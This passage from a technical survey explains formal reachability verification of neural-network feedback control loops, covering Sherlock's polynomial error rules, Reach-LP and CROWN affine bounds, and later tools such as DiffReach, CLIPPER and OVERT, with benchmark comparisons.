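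4. When no direction is left, store the box with its tangent and return to step 1, until the boxes cover D.

The checks in steps 2 and 3 need a guaranteed bound on a polynomial over a box. Dutta and colleagues compute it with affine arithmetic, a refinement of interval arithmetic that tracks linear dependencies. If the bound is too wide, the box ends up smaller than necessary.

If the check in step 2 fails, h is too large for the chosen ε. A small enough h always exists in theory. At the point s, the difference between p and its tangent is zero, and so is its gradient. By Taylor's theorem, the difference at x is then at most ½m‖x − s‖², where m is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of p anywhere in D. For n variables, ‖x − s‖² is at most nh² within the first box, so

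h = √(2ε/(mn))

is small enough. The implementation doesn't compute this value. The user chooses ε and h, and if the check fails, the program raises ε until it succeeds. The boxes it has already stored remain valid, because they meet a stricter tolerance.

### Splitting the polynomial into small summands

The number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of variables. For p(x) = x² on [−1, 1], the tangent at s differs from p by (x − s)², so with ε = 0.01 a piece can extend 0.1 to each side of s, and ten pieces cover the interval. A polynomial that curves similarly in four variables might need ten pieces along each axis, or 10,000 boxes, and each box adds a binary variable to the MILP.

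Dutta and colleagues avoid this by using the low degree of p. A term of degree k involves at most k variables, so a polynomial of degree k is a sum of polynomials in at most k variables each. For a quadratic polynomial, each summand has at most two variables. They build a separate piecewise-linear model of each of the J summands with a tolerance of ε/J, so the errors add up to at most ε.

Four variables form six pairs, so there are at most six summands. Each has to be six times as accurate, which takes about √6 ≈ 2.4 times as many pieces along each axis, or roughly 600 boxes per summand and 3,600 in total. The saving increases quickly with the number of variables, because the number of pairs grows only quadratically. It is also larger for sparse polynomials, which fitting in stages tends to produce. It would be much smaller for a polynomial of high degree with many mixed terms.

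### Two MILPs for the error

Suppose g has K pieces. Piece j covers the box αⱼ ≤ x ≤ βⱼ, where g(x) = gⱼ·x + dⱼ, and the whole of D is the box α ≤ x ≤ β. Let y be the output of g, and give each piece a variable wⱼ that must be 0 or 1. The constraints are

- w₁ + … + w_K = 1
- αⱼwⱼ + α(1 − wⱼ) ≤ x ≤ βⱼwⱼ + β(1 − wⱼ) for every j
- gⱼ·x + dⱼ − 2M(1 − wⱼ) ≤ y ≤ gⱼ·x + dⱼ + 2M(1 − wⱼ) for every j

The first line selects exactly one piece. For that piece, wⱼ = 1, so the second line requires x to lie in its box and the third line becomes y = gⱼ·x + dⱼ. For every other piece, the second line only requires x to lie in D, and the third line allows y to differ from that piece's affine function by up to 2M. If M is at least as large as the absolute value of g and of every affine piece on D, the difference never exceeds 2M, so the third line excludes nothing for these pieces.

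The error analysis combines these constraints with the exact encoding of the ReLU network from the previous section:

maximize and minimize u − y subject to

- the network's constraints, which force u = c(x)
- the constraints for g, with the same x
- x in D

The combined program needs the shared x to bound the difference tightly. In the scalar loop, the network and the function −0.5x both have the range [−0.5, 0.5]. The ranges alone imply only that the two differ by at most 1, but in the combined program the difference is always 0. Sherlock solves both programs by alternating local search with solver queries.

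Let A and B be the lower and upper bounds that Sherlock returns. For every x in D, c(x) − g(x) lies between A and B, and g(x) − p(x) lies between −ε and ε. Adding the two gives

c(x) ∈ p(x) + [A − ε, B + ε],

which is the polynomial rule. One detail makes the interval slightly wider than necessary. Neighbouring boxes share a face, and their tangents may have different values there. A MILP cannot exclude the boundary of a box, since that would take a strict inequality, so the solver may choose either value. The constraints thus allow every true value of g and a few extra ones, and extra values can only widen the interval.

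The whole computation is sound because each of its steps is sound. If X contains every state the loop can be in at a reading, the Taylor model for u contains every output the network can produce from those states. Flow* then encloses every solution of the differential equation that starts from one of those states with one of those inputs, so the next X contains every state the loop can be in at the next reading. As with Sherlock's output ranges, this guarantee depends on the MILP solver making no harmful rounding errors.

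The rule has two sources of error. One is the actual difference between the network and the polynomial, which the MILPs measure without relaxing the network. A higher polynomial degree can reduce this difference. The other is ε, which the user can reduce, but a smaller ε requires more pieces and more binary variables.

Dutta and colleagues also considered a more direct alternative: treating each affine region of the network as a separate mode of the closed loop and analyzing the resulting system with a tool for switching systems. However, the number of regions can be exponential in the number of neurons, and Flow* would lose precision each time a flowpipe crossed the boundary between two regions. In their experiments, g never had more than 156 pieces in a control step.

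### What the rule looks like for TORA

For their main TORA experiment, Dutta and colleagues enlarged the initial set to a box 0.1 wide in each variable, ten times as wide as the box on which the simple pairing had failed. Here x₁ starts between 0.6 and 0.7, x₂ between −0.7 and −0.6, x₃ between −0.4 and −0.3, and x₄ between 0.5 and 0.6. The fitted polynomial for the first control step is

p(x) = 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄ + quadratic terms,

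and the error analysis gives I = [−0.0178211, 0.0178211].

The linear terms alone vary by about 0.43 over the box, so an exact output range for this controller would be between 0.40 and 0.47 wide. Given only that range, Flow* would have to treat its full width as unexplained uncertainty. With the rule, the unexplained part is only 0.036 wide.

The difference is already noticeable after 0.1 time units, a tenth of the first control step. With the rule, Flow* bounds x₄ between 0.49 and 0.60 at that point. The output range alone would give about 0.48 to 0.62, because it doesn't capture how the controller pushes x₄ down harder when x₄ is large. Flow* completed all 20 control steps with the rule, and the largest error interval was ±0.068, almost four times the first one.

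### Benchmarks and run times

The paper's tables cover ten loops with two to four state variables. Dutta and colleagues trained the controllers, which have 56 to 500 neurons, to imitate model predictive control, a method that computes each control input by optimizing over a short prediction of the future. Every loop has a small time-varying disturbance. The stated goal is to prove that all state variables stay within [−2, 2] for 20 to 100 control steps. This goal cannot apply to the tenth loop, a car that starts with x₁ near 9.5, outside this range, so its only result is the flowpipe.

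Dutta and colleagues used quadratic polynomials throughout and ran everything on a laptop. In the table, the error is the largest half-width of the error interval over all control steps. Sherlock's share is the time spent on the MILPs, including local search.

| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons (layers) | Error | Total time | Sherlock | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 (5) | 0.66 | 6.5 s | 14% | 81% |
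| 2 | 2 | 156 (6) | 0.2 | 46 s | 42% | 54% |
| 3 | 2 | 56 (5) | 0.019 | 40.4 s | 11% | 86% |
| 4 | 3 | 156 (6) | 0.037 | 21.8 s | 63% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 156 (6) | 0.00007 | 19.5 s | 45% | 51% |
| 6 | 3 | 106 (5) | 0.027 | 15.3 s | 12% | 83% |
| 7 | 3 | 500 (2) | 0.012 | 57.4 s | 93% | 5% |
| 8 | 4 | 106 (5) | 0.06 | 13.1 s | 13% | 75% |
| 9 (TORA) | 4 | 300 (3) | 0.068 | 36.7 s | 80% | 16% |
| 10 (car) | 4 | 500 (1) | 0.02 | 1,081 s | 0.85% | 98% |

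Regression and the construction of g never took more than 9 percent of the time, so the MILPs and Flow* took almost all of it. The split between the two depended on the benchmark, with the MILPs taking 93 percent of the time on benchmark 7 and less than 1 percent on the car.

The percentages partly depend on how hard the plant is to analyze, so the absolute times are a better measure of how hard the MILPs were to solve. Per control step, the MILPs took about 0.03 seconds on benchmark 1, 1.5 seconds on TORA and 2.7 seconds on benchmark 7. Time mostly rises with the number of neurons, but the car's controller has as many neurons as benchmark 7's and needed only about 0.2 seconds per step. Its neurons form a single layer, and the car's initial set is smaller, which probably leaves fewer unstable ReLUs. The car took 18 minutes in total because Flow* used Taylor models of order 30 for it, compared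 with order 4 or 5 for the other plants.

Benchmark 1 shows that a rule can be quite inaccurate and still suffice. The rule's error reached ±0.66, but the controller updates its output every 0.2 seconds, so an error of this size can change the velocity by only about 0.13 before the next reading. That change is small compared with the safe range of [−2, 2].

An eleventh loop, a quadrotor with 17 state variables, is missing from the tables. Dutta and colleagues report that they computed its flowpipe for 10 seconds of flight, with an error of at most 0.00018 in the piecewise-linear approximations, but they give no run time. The example is easier than one might expect for 17 variables, because eight of them start from a single known value and the other nine from intervals of width 0.01. The network also supplies only one control input, in the equation for vertical velocity, while the equations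 for the rotation contain their own stabilizing terms.

When a proof fails, the property may be false or the enclosures may be too loose. To tell the two apart, Dutta, Chen and colleagues search for an actual trajectory that violates the property, using gradient descent with random restarts (*Sherlock*, a tool demonstration abstract, 2019). If they find one, they add it to the training data, retrain the controller and try the proof again.

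### Large initial sets and diverging trajectories

Dutta and colleagues name two situations in which the method performs poorly. The first is a large initial set, which either leads to a large error interval or requires a high-degree polynomial.

Much of this is due to the kinks of the ReLUs. On the interval [−r, r], the best quadratic approximation of max(x, 0) has an error of r/16, so the error grows in proportion to the width of the set. Halving the error takes roughly twice the degree, and in four variables, going from degree two to degree four raises the number of coefficients from 15 to 70. A higher degree also gives summands in more variables, so splitting the polynomial helps less.

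Large sets can also cause trouble on the plant's side. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies tools that, like Flow*, expand a plant's nonlinear functions in a Taylor series around a point. The series converges only up to the distance of the nearest point, possibly a complex number, where the function blows up. If the set extends beyond that distance, raising the degree makes the enclosure worse. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range. Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate the function over the whole interval, give an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

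This would probably not have changed the 2019 results. Xie and Alanwar show that their method gives the same results as Taylor expansion on polynomial plants, and only moderate gains for functions without such singularities. The plants in the tables contain only polynomials, sines and cosines. The regression for the controller doesn't have the problem either, because it fits p to samples from the whole box.

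The second difficult situation arises when the plant's trajectories move apart before they converge, as the quadrotor's do. Any error in the flowpipe then grows with the distance between trajectories, however accurate the rule is. In both situations one can split the initial set into smaller cells and analyse each separately, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables that need splitting. Later tools also have difficulty with large initial sets. Huang and colleagues found that POLAR's run time on a quadrotor with 12 state variables rose rapidly with the width of the initial set.

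### Objections from later work

*ReachNN* criticizes the method for being limited to ReLU networks. Sherlock's piecewise-linear encoding of other activation functions could in principle remove this limit, but Dutta and colleagues report no experiments with it, so the criticism is fair in practice. ReachNN handles any network whose output changes at a bounded rate. It fits Bernstein polynomials and bounds their error by sampling instead of with a MILP.

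That generality made ReachNN slower than Sherlock on networks that both can handle. Both tools proved the property for all six ReLU controllers in the *ReachNN* comparison. Sherlock took between 3 and 139 seconds, and ReachNN took between 128 and 7,842. Sherlock was 7 times as fast in the closest case and more than 450 times as fast on the largest network, which has 100 neurons in each hidden layer. *ReachNN* attributes the difference mainly to the large number of samples that its error bound requires. The MILP doesn't need samples because it uses the network's weights directly.

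Sherlock's advantage did not last. Huang and colleagues ran Sherlock, POLAR and ReachNN* (a version of ReachNN that uses a GPU) on the same six ReLU benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Sherlock | ReachNN* | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 s | 29 s | 13 s |
| 2 | 3 s | 5 s | 1 s |
| 3 | 143 s | 89 s | 13 s |
| 4 | 21 s | 9 s | 1 s |
| 5 | 15 s | 117 s | 5 s |
| 6 (TORA) | 35 s | 1,130 s | 19 s |

POLAR, which passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer and uses no MILP, was the fastest on all six, running 2 to 21 times as fast as Sherlock. The times cover the whole analysis, including the flowpipes, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from avoiding the MILPs. POLAR also handles other activation functions.

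Huang and colleagues also object that methods which approximate the whole network at once from samples do not scale beyond a few input dimensions. Wang and colleagues repeat this objection and conclude that layer-by-layer methods have superseded whole-network approximation. The objection applies more to ReachNN than to Sherlock. ReachNN samples a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Sherlock uses samples only to choose the polynomial, and a quadratic polynomial in 17 variables has 171 coefficients. The number of pieces in g can grow quickly, but the decomposition limits this growth for polynomials of low degree.

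The experiments don't settle whether Sherlock can generally handle plants with many state variables. The quadrotor shows that it can handle 17 in at least one favourable case. In POLAR's tests, all the plants with six or more state variables have sigmoid or tanh controllers, which Sherlock could not analyse. None of these comparisons shows Sherlock failing on a plant of that size with a ReLU controller.

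It is also unclear how much the method gains from polynomials of degree two. In the TORA rule, the largest quadratic coefficient is 0.00071, and the ten quadratic terms together contribute at most about 0.001 anywhere in the box, far less than the error of 0.018. *ReachNN* proved its six ReLU benchmarks with polynomials of degree one in each variable. If p is affine, u − p(x) is a linear expression in the variables of the network's MILP, so two MILPs give the error interval directly, without the function g or its tolerance.

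## Reach-LP and affine bounds on the controller

Reach-LP computes two affine functions of the state that bound the controller's output from below and above. It uses only matrix products and avoids solving a MILP, but gives a wider error interval. If the plant is linear, substituting these bounds reduces the one-step problem to small linear programs. If the current set is also a box, a formula solves them. Everett, Habibi and How presented a first version of Reach-LP in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021). The longer journal version adds the formula, control limits, polynomial plants and a more selective way of splitting the initial set.

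### Two lines around an unstable ReLU

Let s again be the input of an unstable ReLU, with bounds L < 0 < U, and let z be its output. The relaxed MILP encoding already supplied a straight line that bounds z from above:

z ≤ U(s − L)/(U − L).

From below, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid:

z ≥ αs.

For s ≥ 0 this holds because αs ≤ s, and for s < 0 because αs ≤ 0. The upper line cannot be improved, but there is no single best lower line, because α = 0 makes it exact for negative inputs and α = 1 for positive ones.

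Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, choose the slope α that minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area, (1 − α)U²/2 + αL²/2, is linear in α, so the minimum is at an endpoint. They therefore set α = 1 if U ≥ |L| and α = 0 otherwise. Their method, called CROWN, works for any activation function that fits between two known lines. For sigmoid and tanh, they use tangents and chords.

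Zhang and colleagues built CROWN to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives both lines the slope U/(U − L). CROWN's adaptive slope let it certify changes 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin could on large ReLU classifiers. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes every α by gradient steps. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that for a ReLU this moves only the lower line.

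### From one neuron to the whole network

CROWN starts at the output and works back to the input. To bound u from above:

1. Write u as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. The result is affine in the inputs of that layer's neurons, which are themselves affine in the outputs of the layer before. Multiply out and collect the coefficients.
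4. Repeat until only the state x is left.

Swapping the roles of the two lines gives the lower bound. For a controller with several outputs, the result is

Gx + g ≤ u ≤ Hx + h for every x in the current set,

where G and H are matrices and g and h are vectors.

CROWN must first compute L and U for every neuron. It goes through the layers in order and applies the same procedure to each neuron, starting from that neuron instead of the output. For m layers of n neurons, the total computation is of order m²n³. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

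Affine bounds can be tighter than interval bounds because collecting coefficients before taking any maximum lets terms cancel. In the scalar loop's controller, interval arithmetic bounded p + q by 2. Adding the affine upper bounds p ≤ (1 + x)/2 and q ≤ (1 − x)/2 cancels x and bounds p + q by 1, its true maximum. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, gives the same explanation for the tighter bounds.

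For the controller's output u = −0.5p + 0.5q on [−1, 1], an upper bound needs the lower line of p and the upper line of q. With α = 1 this gives

u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.25 − 0.75x,

and the lower bound is −0.25 − 0.75x. With α = 0, the term −0.5x disappears and the two bounds are ±0.25 − 0.25x. The true output, −0.5x, lies between the lines in both cases.

### One linear program per face

Let the plant be x' = Ax + Bu + k, with a constant vector k. To bound the next set in a direction a, we need the maximum of

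a·x' = (aA)x + (aB)u + a·k.

Where an entry of aB is positive, a larger control input moves the state further in direction a, so Reach-LP replaces that input with its upper bound, and with its lower bound where the entry is negative. The result is an affine function M·x + r, whose maximum over the current set gives one face of the next set.

If the current set is a polyhedron, each maximum is a linear program whose only unknowns are the n state variables. The neurons have dropped out. If the set is a box with centre x̄ and half-widths εₖ, the program has an explicit solution, because each variable simply goes to whichever end the sign of its coefficient favours:

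maximum = M·x̄ + Σₖ εₖ|Mₖ| + r.

For a ball in another norm, the sum becomes the dual norm of the vector with entries εₖMₖ, which for a Euclidean ball is the radius times the Euclidean length of M. The formula returns the same sets as the LP solver in less time. In tests by Everett and colleagues, it cut one computation from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds and another from 2.4 to 0.11 seconds.

In the scalar loop, x' = x + u. With α = 1 for both ReLUs, x' lies between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25, so the next set is [−0.5, 0.5], which is exact. With α = 0, x' lies between 0.75x − 0.25 and 0.75x + 0.25, so the next set is [−1, 1]. Both sets are tighter than the [−1.5, 1.5] that follows from the controller's exact output range, because both choices of α bound u in terms of x. Over repeated steps, the computed set halves each time with α = 1, as the true set does, stays at [−1, 1] with α = 0, and grows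 without limit with output ranges alone.

The α that works best for the loop, α = 1, gives looser output bounds for the network on its own. It allows u to be anywhere in [−1, 1], twice the true range, whereas α = 0 gives exactly [−0.5, 0.5]. Tuning the slopes for the tightest output range would therefore lead to the wrong choice for this loop.

The area rule gives α = 1 on [−1, 1], but it isn't always right either. If the loop starts in [−0.5, 1], the rule gives α = 1 for p and α = 0 for q, and the computed next set is [−0.5, 0.5]. The true set is [−0.25, 0.5], which α = 1 for both ReLUs would have given. Slopes optimized for x' avoid this loss, and Reach-LP can use them because it accepts any relaxation of the network given as affine bounds.

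### Noise, control limits and polynomial plants

An unknown disturbance on the plant, bounded in each coordinate, enters a·x' linearly, so Reach-LP adds whichever extreme value is worse for each face. With sensor noise, the controller receives x plus noise, so CROWN has to bound the network over a slightly larger set. The noise also enters a·x' through the slope of the affine bound, and Reach-LP again uses the worst extreme. These guarantees hold for any distribution of disturbance or noise within the limits.

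The affine bounds somewhat overestimate the effect of sensor noise. If the sensor in the scalar loop can be off by ν, the true set of next states extends to 0.5 + 0.5ν, but the bounds with α = 1 give 0.5 + ν because the bound on u is steeper than u.

Real actuators have limits, so the plant often receives a clipped version of the network's output. Clipping the affine bounds directly can make the maximization non-convex. Everett and colleagues adopt a solution from *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) and write the clipping as two more ReLU layers:

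clip(u) = u_max − ReLU(u_max − u_min − ReLU(u − u_min)).

The formula is exact, but CROWN also has to relax the new ReLUs, which loosens the bounds. The lower bound on each new ReLU must have slope 0, since otherwise the resulting bounds could exceed the limits these ReLUs represent.

If the plant also contains a polynomial in x, the objective is M·x plus that polynomial, and finding its maximum can be NP-hard. Everett and colleagues introduce new variables for products until every term has degree at most two. For example, x₁x₂x₃x₄ becomes s₁s₂ with s₁ = x₁x₂ and s₂ = x₃x₄. They then collect all pairwise products in a matrix S. The constraints are linear in S except the requirement that S have rank one, which they replace with the weaker condition that S has no negative eigenvalues. This relaxes the plant as well as the network. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that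 solvers can handle but that takes more computation than an LP, so Reach-LP loses much of its speed advantage on polynomial plants.

### Splitting the initial set

The linear bounds on a ReLU tighten as L and U get closer together, and on a small enough set many ReLUs are stable and need no relaxation. Reach-LP therefore splits the initial set into cells, analyzes each cell separately and takes the union of the results. In the scalar loop, splitting at x = 0 makes both ReLUs stable on each side, so the next set is exact for any α.

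Dividing each of n variables into r intervals gives rⁿ cells, and the running time grows in proportion. With two intervals per variable, a plant with two variables has 4 cells, one with six has 64, and one with 270 has about 10⁸¹. In large plants, one can split only the few variables that matter most.

A uniform grid also spends time on cells whose bounds are already tight. Everett and colleagues instead simulate random trajectories and draw a box around the simulated states at each step. They then pick the cell whose computed sets extend furthest beyond these boxes, cut it in half and analyse both halves. Cells whose sets stay inside the boxes need no further cuts, because the union of all the sets must still contain the states that the loop is known to reach. The simulations only affect where cells are cut, so missed trajectories cannot make the result unsound.

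### Comparison with Reach-SDP

Reach-SDP, by Hu and colleagues, was the strongest competitor to Reach-LP at the time. It describes the activation functions by quadratic constraints and computes the reachable sets of a linear plant by semidefinite programming. Everett and colleagues compared the two methods on a double integrator, a point mass with position and velocity as state variables and acceleration as the control input. The controller has two hidden layers of five ReLUs each.

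The error, a measure of conservatism, is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus 1. An error of 0 would be perfect. The methods in the first two rows of the table pass only an output range from the network to the plant.

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Output range from CROWN | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Output range from simulation-guided intervals | 0.89 s | 70,218 |
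| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 0.26 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 43 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 670 s | 12 |

Everett and colleagues report that Reach-LP is 5 times less conservative than Reach-SDP and takes 150 times less computation time. They compare Reach-LP on 16 cells with Reach-SDP on the undivided set. With equal numbers of cells, Reach-SDP's semidefinite relaxation gives a smaller error, by a factor of about 8 on the undivided set and 3 on 16 cells, but takes about 2,500 times as long. Reach-LP does better in the reported comparison because it is fast enough to split the set and still finish sooner.

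The error is also a ratio of areas, so differences in error look larger than the differences in width. An error of 34 means the set is about 6 times as wide as the simulated one in each direction, and an error of 207 means it is about 14 times as wide.

The first and third rows give a cleaner comparison because both methods use CROWN and take about the same time. Keeping u tied to x reduces the error by a factor of about 400.

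Adding layers to the controller slows Reach-SDP far more than Reach-LP. On controllers with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-LP always finished in less than 0.75 seconds, while Reach-SDP needed more than 800 seconds for ten layers.

Three more experiments test other kinds of plant. The first is a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two layers of 32 neurons. Computing the reachable sets for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, took 0.11 seconds, with and without noise. The second is a model of a component of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables and three control inputs, and the computation took about 25 seconds. Everett and colleagues plot only two of the 270 variables and give no error, so this demonstrates speed more than accuracy. The third is a polynomial system, a Duffing oscillator (a spring with an added cubic force), over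 six steps of 0.3 seconds. The computed sets contained all simulated states but were visibly looser than for the linear plants.

### The error of one-step boxes

Reach-LP restarts from a new box or polyhedron after every step, so it suffers from the wrapping effect. In the double integrator tests, every method's bounds became looser with each step. Everett and colleagues call this accumulated looseness an open problem and suggest computing several steps at once.

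One way to reduce the over-approximation is to choose better enclosing shapes. For the square that rotates by 45 degrees, a shape that rotates with it adds no error. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) chooses new face directions at every step, based on the singular value decomposition of the network's linear layers and the shape of its activation functions. It then tightens each face by branch and bound. Using more faces also tightens Reach-LP's bounds, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of faces.

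The other way is to take symbolic steps, as Sherlock could with its learned plants. CROWN can propagate its linear bounds back through N copies of the controller and the plant to the initial state. If N covers the whole horizon, this is called *one-shot* reachability. For the rotating square, two steps combine into a rotation by 90 degrees, so the box after two steps is exact.

The ReLUs in every copy still need relaxing, so one-shot bounds are not exact in general. They also take more computation. N copies have N times as many layers, so by the estimate for CROWN, the work grows roughly with N². *TTT* (2024) addresses this trade-off with an algorithm that refines the analysis over time steps according to a computing budget. On several neural feedback loops with nonlinear plants, the algorithm reached the same error as earlier hand-tuned schedules in 20 to 70 percent less time.

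### Verifying a small controller that follows a large planner

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) applies one-shot analysis to robots whose plans come from diffusion models, flow-matching models or vision-language models. These planners can have millions of parameters, far too many for useful bounds. In one test, the computed reachable sets grew without limit even for a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, although its actual trajectories stayed bounded.

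Nath and colleagues therefore leave the planner out of the proof. They take one plan from the planner, treat it as a fixed list of points, and train a small tracking network to follow it. This network receives the differences between the next few points and the current state, and typically has two hidden layers of eight neurons. CROWN then computes sets that contain every state the loop of tracking network and plant can reach over the 100-step horizon. If these sets avoid all obstacles and end in the goal, they add the plan to a library. At run time, the robot gets a new plan from the planner and follows the most similar plan in the library instead.

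From one set of starting states, a vision-language model's plans were safe in only 16 percent of 50 trials, even with the tracking network. For a diffusion planner, 94 percent of 126 plans were safe. Every plan in the library is safe for all states in the starting set and all disturbances within the assumed limits, because Nath and colleagues discard any plan they cannot certify. This guarantee still helps a robot that only has to find one good plan.

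The computation took about two minutes for a planar quadcopter with six state variables and 36 minutes for a three-dimensional one with 12, so it has to happen in advance.

They also illustrate the limits of simulation. In one scenario, only seven of a million random runs ended in a collision, while the computed sets overlapped the obstacle straight away. An overlap alone would not prove that a collision is possible, but in this case the seven collisions confirm that it is.

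### Nonlinear plants in continuous time

Reach-LP's substitution relies on a linear plant. *Efficient interaction-aware interval analysis of neural network feedback loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) extends the idea to nonlinear differential equations. It tracks lower and upper bounds on each of the n state variables, which gives a system with 2n variables. A single trajectory of this system gives a box that bounds the state at each time. The simpler version inserts bounds on the network's output into the plant and assumes the worst case for each coordinate separately. The "interaction-aware" version uses bounds on the plant's partial derivatives to retain, to first order, how a change in the state affects the plant both directly and through the controller. The paper applies the method to a vehicle platoon with up to 200 state variables.

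This method still stores a box at each moment. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Keyi Shen and Glen Chou remove the boxes by combining CROWN with Taylor models. A Taylor model with a linear polynomial is equivalent to a pair of affine bounds with equal slopes. The scalar loop's bounds for α = 1, u ∈ −0.75x + [−0.25, 0.25], already have this form. In general, CROWN's two slopes differ, so Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, forces them to be equal.

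CROWN also takes a box as its input, but here the state is a Taylor model, c + Az + r, with z in a box and r in the error interval. DiffReach treats this expression as an extra linear layer in front of the network and runs CROWN with z and r as the inputs. The resulting bounds on u are affine in z, so they can be used directly in the flowpipe computation for the plant. Sherlock's polynomial rule is similar, but uses regression and MILPs instead of CROWN.

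Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on a graphics processor. On a quadrotor, DiffReach was slightly slower than immrax, a later interval tool from Jafarpour's group, but gave much tighter sets. Immrax returned sets of infinite volume in up to 95 percent of cases. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, DiffReach took 0.2 seconds for 100 steps, and its position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated trajectories.

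Long horizons remain difficult. Extending the analysis of a quadrotor under neural control to five times the original horizon left 42 percent of the runs with sets of infinite volume. Among the rest, the median volume was almost 19 times that of the simulated states. Splitting the three rotation angles into eight cells reduced these figures to 24 percent and about 6 times.

DiffReach is differentiable, so it can compute how the size of a reachable set changes with the network's weights. Shen and Chou penalize this size during training, which gives networks with much smaller reachable sets and only slightly worse accuracy. They also use DiffReach to choose actions. A robot arm pushing a T-shaped object replanned about ten times per second while computing reachable sets for its candidate plans. The guarantee for that task applies to a learned model of the object's motion, a limitation shared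 by Sherlock's early experiments with learned plants.

Affine bounds can also help a controller that already uses a linearized model. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) subtracts the linearization of a neural plant model from the model's CROWN bounds. The difference is affine, so its extremes over a box take little computation, and they give a guaranteed interval for the linearization error.

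### Branch and bound over the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines affine bounds over many steps with splitting at any point in the loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, represents the controller and a discrete-time plant over the whole horizon as one graph. It bounds each nonlinear function in the plant above and below by affine functions, whose slopes it can optimize much as α-CROWN does, and propagates the bounds backward through the graph. If the result is too loose to prove the property, CLIPPER splits the problem in two and bounds each part again.

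CLIPPER can split the input range of a neuron, which for an unstable ReLU fixes whether it is on or off, or the range of a state variable at any time step. Splitting state variables at any step extends Reach-LP's partitioning, which splits only the initial set. To choose a split, CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate how much each one would improve the bound. On two benchmarks with 96 cells each, splitting at later steps as well as at the start gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, and took 15 to 25 percent more time.

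CLIPPER begins with concrete steps. If the property fails at some step, CLIPPER recomputes the reachable set at that step symbolically, as a function of the initial state and the disturbances. The boxes from the concrete steps then supply the ranges over which the affine bounds have to hold.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of an annual competition for such tools, after replacing the differential equations with update rules. For six of these problems, the table compares CLIPPER with the zonotope tool CORA and with OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which encode the plant and the network as MILPs.

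| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s | 12 s | 111 s |
| TORA | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s | 562 s | 984 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s | 3,941 s | 16,348 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof | unsupported | unsupported |
| Navigation | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s | unsupported | unsupported |
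| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof | unsupported | unsupported |

CLIPPER proved the property in six of the eight problems where it is true, and no other tool proved it in either of the other two. CLIPPER was faster than both MILP tools on every problem they could run, though its use of a graphics processor may account for part of the gap. The MILP tools cannot handle most of the other problems because their encodings require ReLU controllers.

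CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems and had the smallest final sets on six of the 12. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to CLIPPER's use of boxes. The reachable sets rotate as the vehicles turn, so boxes fit them poorly and CLIPPER needs more splitting to compensate.

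## OVERT and piecewise-linear bounds on nonlinear plants

OVERT relaxes the plant and keeps every ReLU of the controller exact, whereas Reach-LP relaxes the controller and, in its basic form, requires a linear plant. Sidrane and colleagues released OVERT as a preprint in 2021 and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022. It takes a discrete-time update rule that may contain polynomials, sines, cosines, exponentials and logarithms, and bounds each of these functions above and below with piecewise-linear functions. Binary variables can select the pieces just as they select the two cases of a ReLU, so a single MILP can describe the whole loop.

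### Splitting the update rule into one-variable functions

Piecewise-linear bounds on a function of several variables can need a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OVERT avoids this by bounding only functions of one variable. Sidrane and colleagues illustrate the method with

f(x, y, z) = sin(x² + y − log z),

where x, y and z each lie between 1 and 2. OVERT gives every intermediate result its own variable:

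- v₁ = x²
- v₂ = v₁ + y
- v₃ = log z
- v₄ = v₂ − v₃
- v₅ = sin v₄

This rewriting is exact, because for any x, y and z the equations have exactly one solution, in which v₅ equals f. The second and fourth equations are linear and stay as they are. The other three each contain a nonlinear function of one variable. To bound these functions, OVERT needs the interval each input can lie in. Here x² lies between 1 and 4 and log z between 0 and 0.69, so v₄ lies between about 1.31 and 6.

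Products and quotients need an extra step. For positive x and y,

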